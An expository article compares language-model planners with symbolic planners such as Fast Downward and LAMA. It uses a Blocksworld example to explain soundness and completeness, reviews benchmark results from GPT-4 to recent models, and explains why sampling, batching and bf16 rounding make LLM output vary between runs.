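# How reliable are language-model planners compared with symbolic planners? Non-determinism, predictability and the checking of plans

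## Planning tasks, plans and the two kinds of planner

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Researchers have built planning programs since the field began, and most are symbolic planners, which search a formal description of the problem. More recently, people have also given planning problems to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write a plan the way they write any other text. Both kinds of planner take in a problem and return a list of actions, but they produce the list in very different ways, and the method determines how much anyone can know about the list before trying it.

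A planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) write a planning task as a tuple Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state and G the set of states that satisfy the goal. The function γ gives the state γ(s, a) that results from taking action a in state s, and is undefined if the preconditions of a do not hold in s. A plan ⟨a₁, …, a_T⟩ is valid if every state s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) is defined and the last one, s_T, is in G.

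One inapplicable action makes a plan invalid, however long the plan is, and a computer can check validity mechanically. Planning researchers often reserve the word "plan" for valid sequences, but an LLM can return invalid ones, so "plan" here means any sequence offered as a solution. These definitions cover only classical planning, in which each action has exactly one outcome and the planner knows the whole starting state.

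The standard language for such tasks is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the first International Planning Competition. A PDDL specification has two parts, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain. The domain file defines the types of object, the relations between them and the actions. The task file names the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Here is one action, adapted from *4 Op-blocks world*, a domain file for a toy world in which a robot hand moves blocks about on a table:

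```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?b) (ontable ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (handempty))
               (not (clear ?b))
               (not (ontable ?b))))
```

The variable `?b` stands for any block. The hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty, the block is clear (nothing is on it), and the block is on the table. Afterwards the hand holds the block and all three conditions are false. The domain has three more actions: `put-down` sets a held block on the table, `stack` sets it on a clear block, and `unstack` lifts a clear block off the one beneath it.

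### Three blocks and three plans

This toy world is Blocksworld, and a single task in it will serve as the example throughout. Block C stands on block A. A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Three plans for it:

| Step | Six-step plan (valid) | Eight-step plan (valid) | Invalid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | unstack C from A | unstack C from A |
| 2 | put down C | stack C on B | put down C |
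| 3 | pick up B | unstack C from B | pick up A |
| 4 | stack B on C | put down C | stack A on B |
| 5 | pick up A | pick up B | pick up B |
| 6 | stack A on B | stack B on C | stack B on C |
| 7 | | pick up A | |
| 8 | | stack A on B | |

The invalid plan fails at step 5 because A now sits on B, so B is not clear and `pick-up` does not apply. Someone skimming could easily miss the fault, since the plan has the same six actions as the six-step plan in a different order, and its first four steps are applicable and achieve half of the goal.

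The eight-step plan works, but it wastes two actions by moving C onto B and off again. Any valid plan needs at least six steps, because all three blocks must move and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down. A and B must move because neither is where the goal puts it, and C must move to free A.

The lecture notes *BLOCKS WORLD* identify this famous task as the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, who studied it in 1975. The task is difficult because achieving either half of the goal first interferes with achieving the other. A planner that first puts A on B has to take A off again before it can move B, while one that first puts B on C has built a tower on top of A, the block it needs next. In the notes' example, a planner puts A on B first, then takes it off, puts it back on the table, and ends up with a valid plan of ten steps. Removing the adjacent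 pair of actions that undo each other (stack A on B, unstack A from B), and then the pair that becomes adjacent as a result, leaves the six-step plan.

### How Fast Downward searches

Most comparisons between LLMs and symbolic planners use Fast Downward or one of its descendants. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes the program, which won the classical track of the International Planning Competition in 2004. It works in three phases: translation, knowledge compilation (a preparatory phase), and search.

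Translation replaces PDDL's true-or-false facts with variables that have a finite range of values. The three-block task has 16 facts (A is on B, A is on the table, the hand is empty, and so on), which allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of true and false. Nearly all of these are impossible, such as those with A on both B and C, or with the hand both empty and full. Only 22 can occur. *Concise finite-domain representations for PDDL planning tasks* (Helmert, 2009) gives the method for finding groups of facts in which at most one can be true at a time. The translator can then merge each group into a single variable. For example, the variable for A's position takes one of four values: on B, on C, on the table, or in the hand.

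The preparatory phase builds data structures that the search uses repeatedly. One gives quick access to the actions that apply in a given state. Another, the causal graph, records which variables depend on which. For example, a parcel's position can change only if a truck is in the right place, but the truck can move regardless of the parcel.

The search then runs forward from the starting state. The planner expands a state by generating every state that one applicable action can reach. It adds the new ones to a waiting list and picks the next state to expand. With three blocks it could try everything, but ten blocks have more than 100 million arrangements, so the order matters a great deal. The planner chooses the order using a heuristic, which is a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. The greedy version of the search always expands the state with the lowest estimate.

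Fast Downward originally used a heuristic based on the causal graph, but it can also use one from an earlier planner, FF, that is easier to follow by hand. The FF heuristic assumes that actions can make facts true but never false. In this relaxed world, the hand stays empty even while it holds C, and B stays clear even with A on top of it. The heuristic estimates the distance to the goal as the length of a plan in the relaxed world. For the starting state of the example, the shortest relaxed plan has five actions: unstack C, pick up A, pick up B, stack A on B, stack B on C. The true distance is six because the hand must also put C down.

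The estimate can also mislead the search. Two actions apply at the start. Lifting C off A leads to a state with an estimate of 5, which is correct. Picking up B leads to a state with an estimate of 4, although the true distance is 7, since B has to go back on the table first. A greedy search therefore picks up B. It next puts B on C, where the estimate is again 4, but the only action available there leads back to a state it has already seen. With that branch exhausted, the search returns to the state with C in the hand, which is still on the waiting list, and goes on to find a valid plan. The bad estimate slows the search a little but does not affect whether the plan is correct. When the search reaches a goal state, it recovers the plan by tracing the links back to the start, and every link is an action whose preconditions it has already tested.

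### Any plan, or the cheapest one

Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires a valid plan with the lowest possible cost. A plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, which equals its length if every action costs 1. Both valid plans in the table solve the satisficing version of the task, but only the six-step plan solves the optimal version.

In Blocksworld, finding a valid plan is much easier than finding a shortest one. A planner can always produce a valid plan by taking every tower apart, laying all the blocks on the table and building the goal from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. Gupta and Nau (1991) proved in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, and computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general method. Blocksworld is also one of the easy domains.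 For planning tasks in general, even deciding whether a valid plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder still.

For optimal planning, symbolic planners commonly use the A\* algorithm. It expands the state with the lowest sum g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the state and h is the estimated cost still to come. If h is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates, A\* returns a lowest-cost plan. The cost of the best relaxed plan, h⁺, is admissible because every real plan also works in the relaxed world. Finding h⁺ exactly takes a lot of computation, so the planner that Helmert and Domshlak (2011) built on Fast Downward uses an admissible approximation called LM-cut.

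LAMA sits between the two. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a satisficing planner that won its track of the 2008 competition and that keeps improving its plan for as long as it is allowed to run. LAMA was built on Fast Downward, and *LAMA 2008 and 2011* covers a later re-implementation in the newer Fast Downward framework. LAMA combines the FF heuristic with a count of the remaining landmarks, which are facts that must become true during every valid plan. In the Blocksworld task, "A is clear" and "the hand holds B" are landmarks. The fewer landmarks remain, the closer the goal probably is. LAMA keeps a separate waiting list for each heuristic and alternates between them, so that the search may still progress when one heuristic is misleading.

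LAMA first runs a greedy search to find a valid plan quickly. It then runs a series of weighted A\* searches, which order states by w·h + g. A large weight w makes the search greedier, and a smaller one makes path cost count for more. Each new search uses a lower weight and discards any path that already costs at least as much as the best plan so far.

Each search also begins again from the starting state. Richter and Westphal chose this because the states left on the waiting list mostly lie near the goal just found, so a search that continued from them would improve the end of the plan but leave a poor beginning unchanged. The eight-step plan has such a beginning, with a detour at steps 2 and 3. LAMA usually runs out of time before proving that its last plan is optimal.

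### How a language model writes a plan

An LLM planner receives the task as text. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) uses prompts that contain the PDDL domain, an example problem with its plan, and a new problem to solve. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a study of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, uses plain English prompts in which a speaker playing with blocks lists the permitted actions and their restrictions. The content is the same as in the PDDL file, but the requirement `(handempty)` becomes a sentence saying that the speaker's hand must be empty. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues give the model only an English description and use the PDDL version to judge its answer.

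The model then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the network computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The software around the network chooses either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until a token marks the end of the answer. Because the choice may be random, the same prompt can produce different plans on different runs.

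Suppose the model has written "unstack C from A, put down C, pick up". The next token might be "B" with probability 0.8 and "A" with probability 0.2 (the numbers are made up). Both choices name an applicable action. If the model writes "A", the plan can still be valid, since the model could then put A back, or even stack it on B and later take it off, as in the ten-step plan from the lecture notes. The plan becomes invalid only if the model writes "pick up B" while A is on top of B. Nothing in the procedure prevents this, because it does not consult a table of facts or test preconditions. It uses only probabilities, which training has made low for bad continuations to varying degrees. The network may well have learned something that works like a record of where the blocks are, but the procedure would run the same way without it.

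The loop also has no way to take a token back. Unlike earlier LLMs, a reasoning model writes out a long stretch of working before its answer. There it can try A first, notice that B is now covered, and start over, then base its final plan on what it found. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested, the limit on this working was 65,536 tokens. The process looks much like search, but the same token-by-token loop produces both the working and the plan, and the model can misjudge a precondition in either.

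An "LLM planner" here writes the plan itself. Many current assistants can also run code, so one could in principle call Fast Downward and pass on its plan, but that would make it a different kind of system. Corrêa and colleagues switched tool use off for this comparison.

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if, given enough time and memory, it finds a valid plan whenever one exists. Fast Downward's main algorithms are forms of best-first search, which is both sound and complete according to Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, although the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the solution. A program that implements a sound and complete algorithm can still have bugs. In *Fast Downward 24.06.1 released*, Helmert (2025) told users to repeat certain experiments because the previous version had read one heuristic's options in the wrong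 order, so that a yes-or-no setting became a limit on the number of states. Corrêa and colleagues point out that an LLM planner is neither sound nor complete, so they ran every plan from a model through a separate checking program and discarded the ones that failed.

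## Soundness, completeness and current success rates

Soundness and completeness are both relative to the domain model. If a PDDL file omits that a door is locked, a sound planner may well produce a plan that requires a robot to go through it.

### Why search gives these guarantees

Forward search is sound because of how the planner adds states to its waiting list. The list begins with the starting state, which the empty plan reaches. After that, the planner adds a state s′ only if it already has a state s and an action a whose preconditions hold in s, and it computes s′ as γ(s, a). So if the stored links leading to s form a sequence of applicable actions, the links leading to s′ do too. By induction, this holds for every state the planner stores. The planner returns a plan only when it reaches a state that satisfies the goal, so the plan it reads off the links is valid. This argument does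 not depend on the heuristic, so a poor heuristic cannot make a returned plan invalid.

To prove completeness, suppose a valid plan exists and passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Whenever the planner expands one of these states, it generates the next one. So until the planner finds a goal state, at least one state on this path is on the waiting list, and the list cannot be empty. There are finitely many states, and the planner never expands the same one twice, so it must eventually reach a goal.

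An empty waiting list therefore proves that no plan exists. Suppose the goal of the three-block task were to have both A on B and B on A. The FF heuristic would not reveal that this is impossible, because both facts can be true together in its relaxed version of the task. The planner would expand all 22 states without reaching the goal, which would prove that the goal is impossible.

The argument assumes that the planner never discards a state it needs, but Fast Downward's causal graph heuristic can assign an infinite distance to a state from which the goal is reachable. The search then treats that state as a dead end. As a safeguard, Helmert added a separate, reliable test that checks the apparent dead ends when no other states remain. If the test does not confirm them all, the search restarts with the FF heuristic, which assigns an infinite distance only to true dead ends. Helmert never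 saw the causal graph heuristic fail on a solvable task.

Other configurations have no such safeguard. *Analyse whether a configuration guarantees completeness* (2026), a thread on Fast Downward's issue tracker, describes tests on a small unsolvable Blocksworld task. A\* with the LM-cut heuristic should report that the task is unsolvable. Enforced hill-climbing, a method that commits to each improvement and never goes back, should report only that it found no solution. The thread also discusses a misleading message that the planner printed when its list of states to explore ran empty. The message said that the planner had completely explored the state space, even in configurations that had skipped parts of it. So a symbolic planner can wrongly report that no plan exists, although the plans it does return are still valid.

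A planner's report that no plan exists is also harder to check than a plan. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert therefore designed certificates of unsolvability, which a planner can output and a separate program can verify efficiently.

### Why a language model has neither property

The soundness argument does not apply to an LLM planner, because the token-by-token loop can add "pick up B" without computing γ or testing a precondition. If the software draws tokens at random from the full distribution, invalid plans are always possible. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so every sequence of tokens, including the invalid three-block plan, has some chance of appearing, however small training makes it.

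Many systems drop the least probable tokens before sampling, so this argument does not apply to them. They still lack the guarantee, because the most probable token can also be wrong. A network could conceivably plan perfectly on every task up to some size, but someone would have to prove this for that particular network, whereas the proof for search covers every task and every heuristic.

Language-model planners are also incomplete. A run can miss a plan that exists, and no number of failed runs proves that there is none. Corrêa and colleagues note that checking every answer with a validator makes the combined system technically sound. The system is still incomplete, however, because the validator can reject plans but not find them.

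### What failure looks like

When Fast Downward stops, it returns an exit code that identifies the outcome. Fast Downward's *Exit Codes* lists 0 for success, 11 for a provably unsolvable task, 12 for a search that ended without a solution, 22 for running out of memory and 23 for running out of time, along with codes for malformed input and bugs. A robot's control software can respond to a 23 by allowing more time or asking a person for help, and it has no bad plan to execute in the meantime.

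When an LLM fails to find a valid plan, it usually returns an invalid one. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave a model Blocksworld tasks and renamed more and more of the predicates, the words for facts such as "clear" and "on". The renaming did not change the possible moves or the shortest plans. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with every predicate renamed. The model attempted a plan every time, so the failures consisted of malformed or inapplicable actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that when no valid plan exists, LLM agents usually fail to report it.

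### How hard planning can get

In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for propositional STRIPS. STRIPS is an older, simpler planning language that PDDL includes. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that planning is as hard as any problem in the class, so a fast general method for planning would give a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE.

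Planning is hard because a task can have so many states. According to lecture slides from the University of Basel, a planner can solve a task in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For example, a hundred true-or-false facts allow about 10³⁰ combinations.

The first half of the proof shows that planning is in PSPACE. An algorithm can guess a plan one action at a time, storing only the current state and the number of steps so far. If a plan exists, there is one that never visits the same state twice. With n facts, such a plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, so the step counter needs only about n bits. A standard theorem then shows how to replace the guessing with a systematic procedure that also uses polynomial memory.

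For the other half, Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Planning*, show how a planning task can simulate a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that uses a polynomial amount of tape. The task's facts record the machine's internal state, its head position and the symbol in each tape cell. The actions correspond to the machine's steps, and the goal is to reach its accepting state. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input, so any method that solves planning tasks can also solve every problem in PSPACE.

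Planning remains difficult even when actions are simple. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* that Bylander's result holds even if actions have at most two preconditions and two effects. For comparison, the `pick-up` action in Blocksworld has three preconditions and four effects.

It can be easy to see that a plan exists but impossible to write it out in a reasonable time. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle always has a solution, but with n discs the shortest one takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. For 16 discs, that is 65,535 moves, which would not fit into an answer of 65,536 tokens because each move takes several tokens to write. Jonsson and Bäckström studied a class of tasks with this property in *Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation*. Their planner can output the beginning of a plan, ready to execute, before it has worked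 out the rest.

Both kinds of planner face this limit. A sound and complete symbolic planner will run out of time or memory on some tasks. An LLM does a limited amount of computation per token and writes a limited number of tokens, so unless PSPACE problems are far easier than computer scientists believe, some of its answers on large tasks must be wrong or missing. More training cannot change that. These limits concern the worst case, so tests are needed to find out how often a planner fails on the tasks people give it.

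### From GPT-4 to the first reasoning models

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues ran an early large test in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. GPT-4, the best model they tried, produced valid plans for about 12% of tasks on average. Its best domain was Blocksworld, where each task had only three to five blocks. It solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld tasks when given an English description and one worked example, and 75 when given the same tasks in PDDL. In Logistics, which involves delivering packages by truck and plane, it solved 28 of 200.

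The researchers then disguised Blocksworld by renaming its actions and facts. GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 tasks when the new names were misleading English words and 12 when they were random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld tasks with their plans, but it then solved only 122 of the 600 test tasks. People who tried Blocksworld tasks did far better than the models.

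Two years later, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine newer LLMs with Fast Downward on 93 tasks from five domains. Fast Downward, run in its LAMA configuration with a limit of ten minutes per task, solved 91 tasks (97.85%). The best LLMs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode and OpenAI's o1, each solved 59 (63.4%).

Goebel and Zips also counted how many steps of each plan were executable before the first violation. Fast Downward's plans averaged 39.56 steps, all executable. Claude's averaged 38.98 steps, of which 19.92 were executable. The contrast is sharpest in Barman, a domain in which a robot mixes drinks and must track which glasses are clean and what each hand is holding. Claude's plans there were about as long as Fast Downward's, averaging 99.9 steps against 98.7, but on average only the first 20.9 were executable. Claude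 solved one of the 14 Barman tasks.

The average of 63.4% combines very different results across domains. Both top models solved every Blocksworld and elevator task, but no LLM solved more than one of the 19 tasks in Tidybot, a domain about tidying a house. Goebel and Zips suspect that the models' training data included some of the easier domains. The study's results cannot rule this out, because all the tasks came from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014.

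### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues avoided this problem by generating 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks are also much larger than those in the 2023 study, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and 470 passengers in Miconic, an elevator domain. Each LLM received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt per task and no tools. VAL, a program that simulates a plan step by step, checked every answer. The symbolic planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

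The paper compares planners by coverage, the number of tasks for which a planner finds a valid plan within its limits. In the May 2026 version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest coverage, with 245 tasks, followed by two newer symbolic planners, Scorpion Maidu with 234 and DecStar with 227. GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, and LAMA, an old symbolic planner, solved 204. GPT-5 looked level with symbolic planners in the first version, from 2025, because that version compared the LLMs only with LAMA.

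The results by domain show how much the totals depend on the choice of tasks:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | What the plan must do | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearrange towers of blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | paint a pattern on floor tiles | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | take elevator passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 |
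| Rovers | coordinate planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | push boxes to their places | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | | 204 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-5 solved 50 more tasks than LAMA in Childsnack and Spanner combined, but LAMA solved 49 more in the other six domains (171 to 122). GPT-5's overall lead of one task therefore depends on those two domains.

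In the Spanner domain, which people find trivial, a worker walks down a one-way path to a gate, picking up spanners that can each tighten only one nut. The obvious solution is to pick up every spanner. But a heuristic calculated as if facts never become false counts a used spanner as still usable, so one spanner appears to be enough for all the nuts. The heuristic therefore gives the search no guidance to pick up more, and a worker who reaches the gate with too few cannot go back. LAMA solved only small Spanner tasks, with plans of at most 21 steps, while GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks.

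Miconic also has a simple method, fetching the passengers one at a time and taking each to the right floor. LAMA solved every task, and GPT-5 solved all but ten. Because the method is so simple, GPT-5 probably failed those tasks because of the length of the plans, which run to 1,438 steps in LAMA's solutions. Rovers requires more coordination, with up to 29 vehicles that have to collect samples, take pictures and transmit data. GPT-5 solved 14 of those tasks and LAMA solved 34.

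However, Corrêa and colleagues found several valid LLM plans of more than 500 steps. If a model had the same chance of an error at every step and errors were independent, 99% accuracy per step would let it complete a 500-step plan less than 1% of the time. To succeed half the time, it could make only about one error in every 720 steps. Real errors are surely not independent, but the calculation gives an idea of how much these models have improved since GPT-4 struggled with five-block problems.

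### The same tasks with meaningless names

Corrêa and colleagues also ran an obfuscated version of every task, with random strings replacing the names of all actions, predicates and objects. LAMA again solved 204 tasks, because its search doesn't use the meanings of names. GPT-5 dropped from 205 to 152, with losses in all eight domains, and DeepSeek R1 dropped from 157 to 93.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell only from 245 to 231 when the tasks were obfuscated, roughly level with Scorpion Maidu's 234, so it can mostly plan without familiar words. GPT-4, by contrast, succeeded only 12 times in 600 on tiny Blocksworld tasks with random names. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost little in total (155 to 146), but it used far more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks it solved. Its Blocksworld score rose from 21 to 28. Each task was attempted only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

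The LLMs need far more computing power than LAMA to achieve their coverage. LAMA ran on a single processor core, while DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of GPU memory, over a hundred times LAMA's memory limit. Corrêa and colleagues paid about $100 for GPT-5's answers, so trying a few tasks is cheap, but they judge LLMs to be orders of magnitude less efficient than specialised planners.

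The best LLM has caught up with the best symbolic planners on coverage in this test, though its lead of 11 tasks is small enough that a different set of domains could reverse it. It still lacks their guarantee that any plan returned is valid. Scorpion Maidu returned no plan for the 126 tasks it missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 115, and without VAL a user would have had no dependable way to tell its invalid plans from its 245 valid ones.

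### Newer models

The older benchmarks are now close to solved, though not by every recent model. *PlanBench*, which grew out of the 2023 tests, includes disguised versions of Blocksworld and Logistics. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash on its own averages 97% on four PlanBench datasets. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than as part of a system that writes PDDL and calls a symbolic planner. That system scored 100% on three of the four datasets.

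LLMs can also beat symbolic planners on tasks whose structure a search does not exploit. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tests Gemini 3 Pro on a family of Blocksworld tasks that split into separate chains of moves. The model outperformed both LAMA and A\* with LM-cut. Its reasoning grew linearly in length with the complexity of the plan, which suggests that it followed a step-by-step procedure suited to these tasks and had little need to search. The Spanner results fit the same explanation.

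Results are more mixed outside the standard planning domains. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on problems about topological relations such as knots and enclosure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest planning average, at only 49.8%. At the easy level it scores 81.9%, against 99.9% for humans. These are not PDDL tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of how Astra would do in Rovers or Miconic, but they show that strong results in one kind of planning need not carry over to another.

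The highest success rates so far come from sliding puzzles. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, gave seven models 320 puzzles on a 4 × 4 board, some with blocked cells, and ran each puzzle three times. The models had to write the whole solution in one response, without tools. Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each produced a valid plan in all 960 trials, and in all 240 trials on a harder set whose shortest solutions were 50 or 60 moves long. Smaller models did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 538 of the 960 trials, and most of its failures were sequences of legal moves that did not reach the goal.

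The prompt asked for a shortest plan, and even the best models usually did not find one. On the main set, only 26.7% of Astra's plans were as short as possible. On the harder set, its plans averaged about 71 moves more than necessary, making them more than twice as long as the shortest ones. A\* with an admissible heuristic guarantees a shortest plan whenever it finishes.

The puzzles also come from a restricted family. Each has a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place, so a model never has to move a tile away from its goal to make progress. Cheng and Ling point out that even within this family, zero observed errors do not prove that the chance of an error is zero. A model with a 1 in 320 chance of failing each attempt would still have about a 5% chance of completing 960 independent trials without a failure. At that failure rate, a warehouse running 1,000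 plans a day would get about three invalid ones a day.

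## Why a language model can give different output for the same input

A planner is non-deterministic if the same input can give different output on different runs. A language model may return two different plans for the same three-block task because the software picks tokens at random, because rounding errors differ between runs, or because the provider has changed the model or its settings. A user can sometimes switch off the random picking, but only whoever runs the model can control the rounding, and only the provider knows everything that has changed.

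### Sampling and temperature

Most language-model software has a setting called the temperature, T, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. It enters the formula that turns the scores zᵢ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this is the formula given earlier. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the highest-scoring tokens and a higher one spreads it more evenly, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. In the earlier example, the token after "pick up" was "B" with probability 0.8 or "A" with probability 0.2, so B is four times as likely as A at T = 1. At other temperatures the ratio is 4 to the power 1/T, so B's probability rises to 0.94 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at T = 2.

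To sample a token, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, it picks "B" if the number is below 0.8 and "A" otherwise, so two runs agree on this token 68% of the time. Two common methods drop unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, top-p sampling would keep both "A" and "B".

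The random numbers used in sampling come from an algorithm, as *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains. The algorithm gives the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. Two runs with the same seed and exactly the same probabilities therefore produce the same text, so sampling is repeatable in principle.

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers and always picks the token with the highest score. Software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually switches to greedy decoding, because the formula would divide by zero at T = 0. If the scores are exactly the same on every run, greedy decoding produces the same text.

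Many reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so users cannot choose greedy decoding. When such a model samples its tokens, a single attempt at a task shows only one of the many plans it could produce.

### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of addition can affect the sum. Language models often run in a 16-bit number format called bf16, which has eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

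A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits this work among many cores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the variation in output is mostly not caused by the order in which the cores finish and add their parts, although people often explain it that way. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time, and a model's normal computation of its scores contains no step that depends on which core finishes first.

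The order of addition changes because of other people's requests. A server processes several requests together, as a batch, to use its hardware efficiently. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole list. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each list among several cores and then combine their partial sums. For example, one core adding 256, 1, 1, 1 from left to right in bf16 gets 256, because 256 + 1 rounds to 256 each time. If two cores split the list, one gets 256 and the other gets 2, which together make 258. The exact answer is 259, which bf16 cannot represent.

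A computation is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Most servers lack this property. They are still deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests, grouped in the same way, would produce the same answers. But a user cannot see or control the other requests in the batch, so to the user the server is non-deterministic.

### From one token to a different plan

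A tiny change in the scores matters only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which two greedy runs produced the same text up to a certain point. For the next token, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each run chose the more probable token, and the texts diverged from there.

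The same can happen in the Blocksworld plan. Suppose that "A" and "B" have nearly equal probabilities after "pick up". When the server is quiet, "B" is slightly more probable, so the model writes "pick up B" and goes on to write the valid six-step plan. When the server is busy, different rounding makes "A" slightly more probable, so the model writes "pick up A" and continues from there. "Stack A on B" is a likely next step, since A on B is half of the goal. If the model then writes "pick up B", it has produced the invalid plan from the earlier table.

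The model could still recover after the flipped token by taking A off B again, so the flip is not itself a mistake. A flip one action earlier, from "put down C" to "stack C on B", could lead to the valid eight-step plan instead. In a reasoning model, the flip may come in the reasoning, thousands of tokens before the plan, where it can change which idea the model tries first.

### How often the text changes

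Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs gave the same first 102 tokens. At token 103, the model gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in the other eight. When the lab used batch-invariant routines, whose results don't depend on how many requests are processed together, all 1,000 texts were identical.

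Yuan and colleagues measured how hardware and batch size affect accuracy. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. In bf16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or about three problems. The length of its answers also varied, with a typical standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Two models that do not write out long reasoning varied in accuracy by less than two points on the same contest.

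Precision made a large difference. The reasoning model gave diverging answers to more than 90% of the questions on another mathematics test in bf16, but to only 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found a similar contrast when changing only the batch size. In bf16, the first generated token changed for 2.1% of the texts, and by the twentieth token the two runs differed for 25%. In FP32 the tokens never differed. Khatri's models continued raw text such as film reviews, where many next words are plausible, so the rates could well be lower for plans.

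Rounding mainly affects uncertain choices. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities over 50 runs in *Beyond Reproducibility*. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The pattern was similar across four models from different companies, four types of GPU, and model sizes from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

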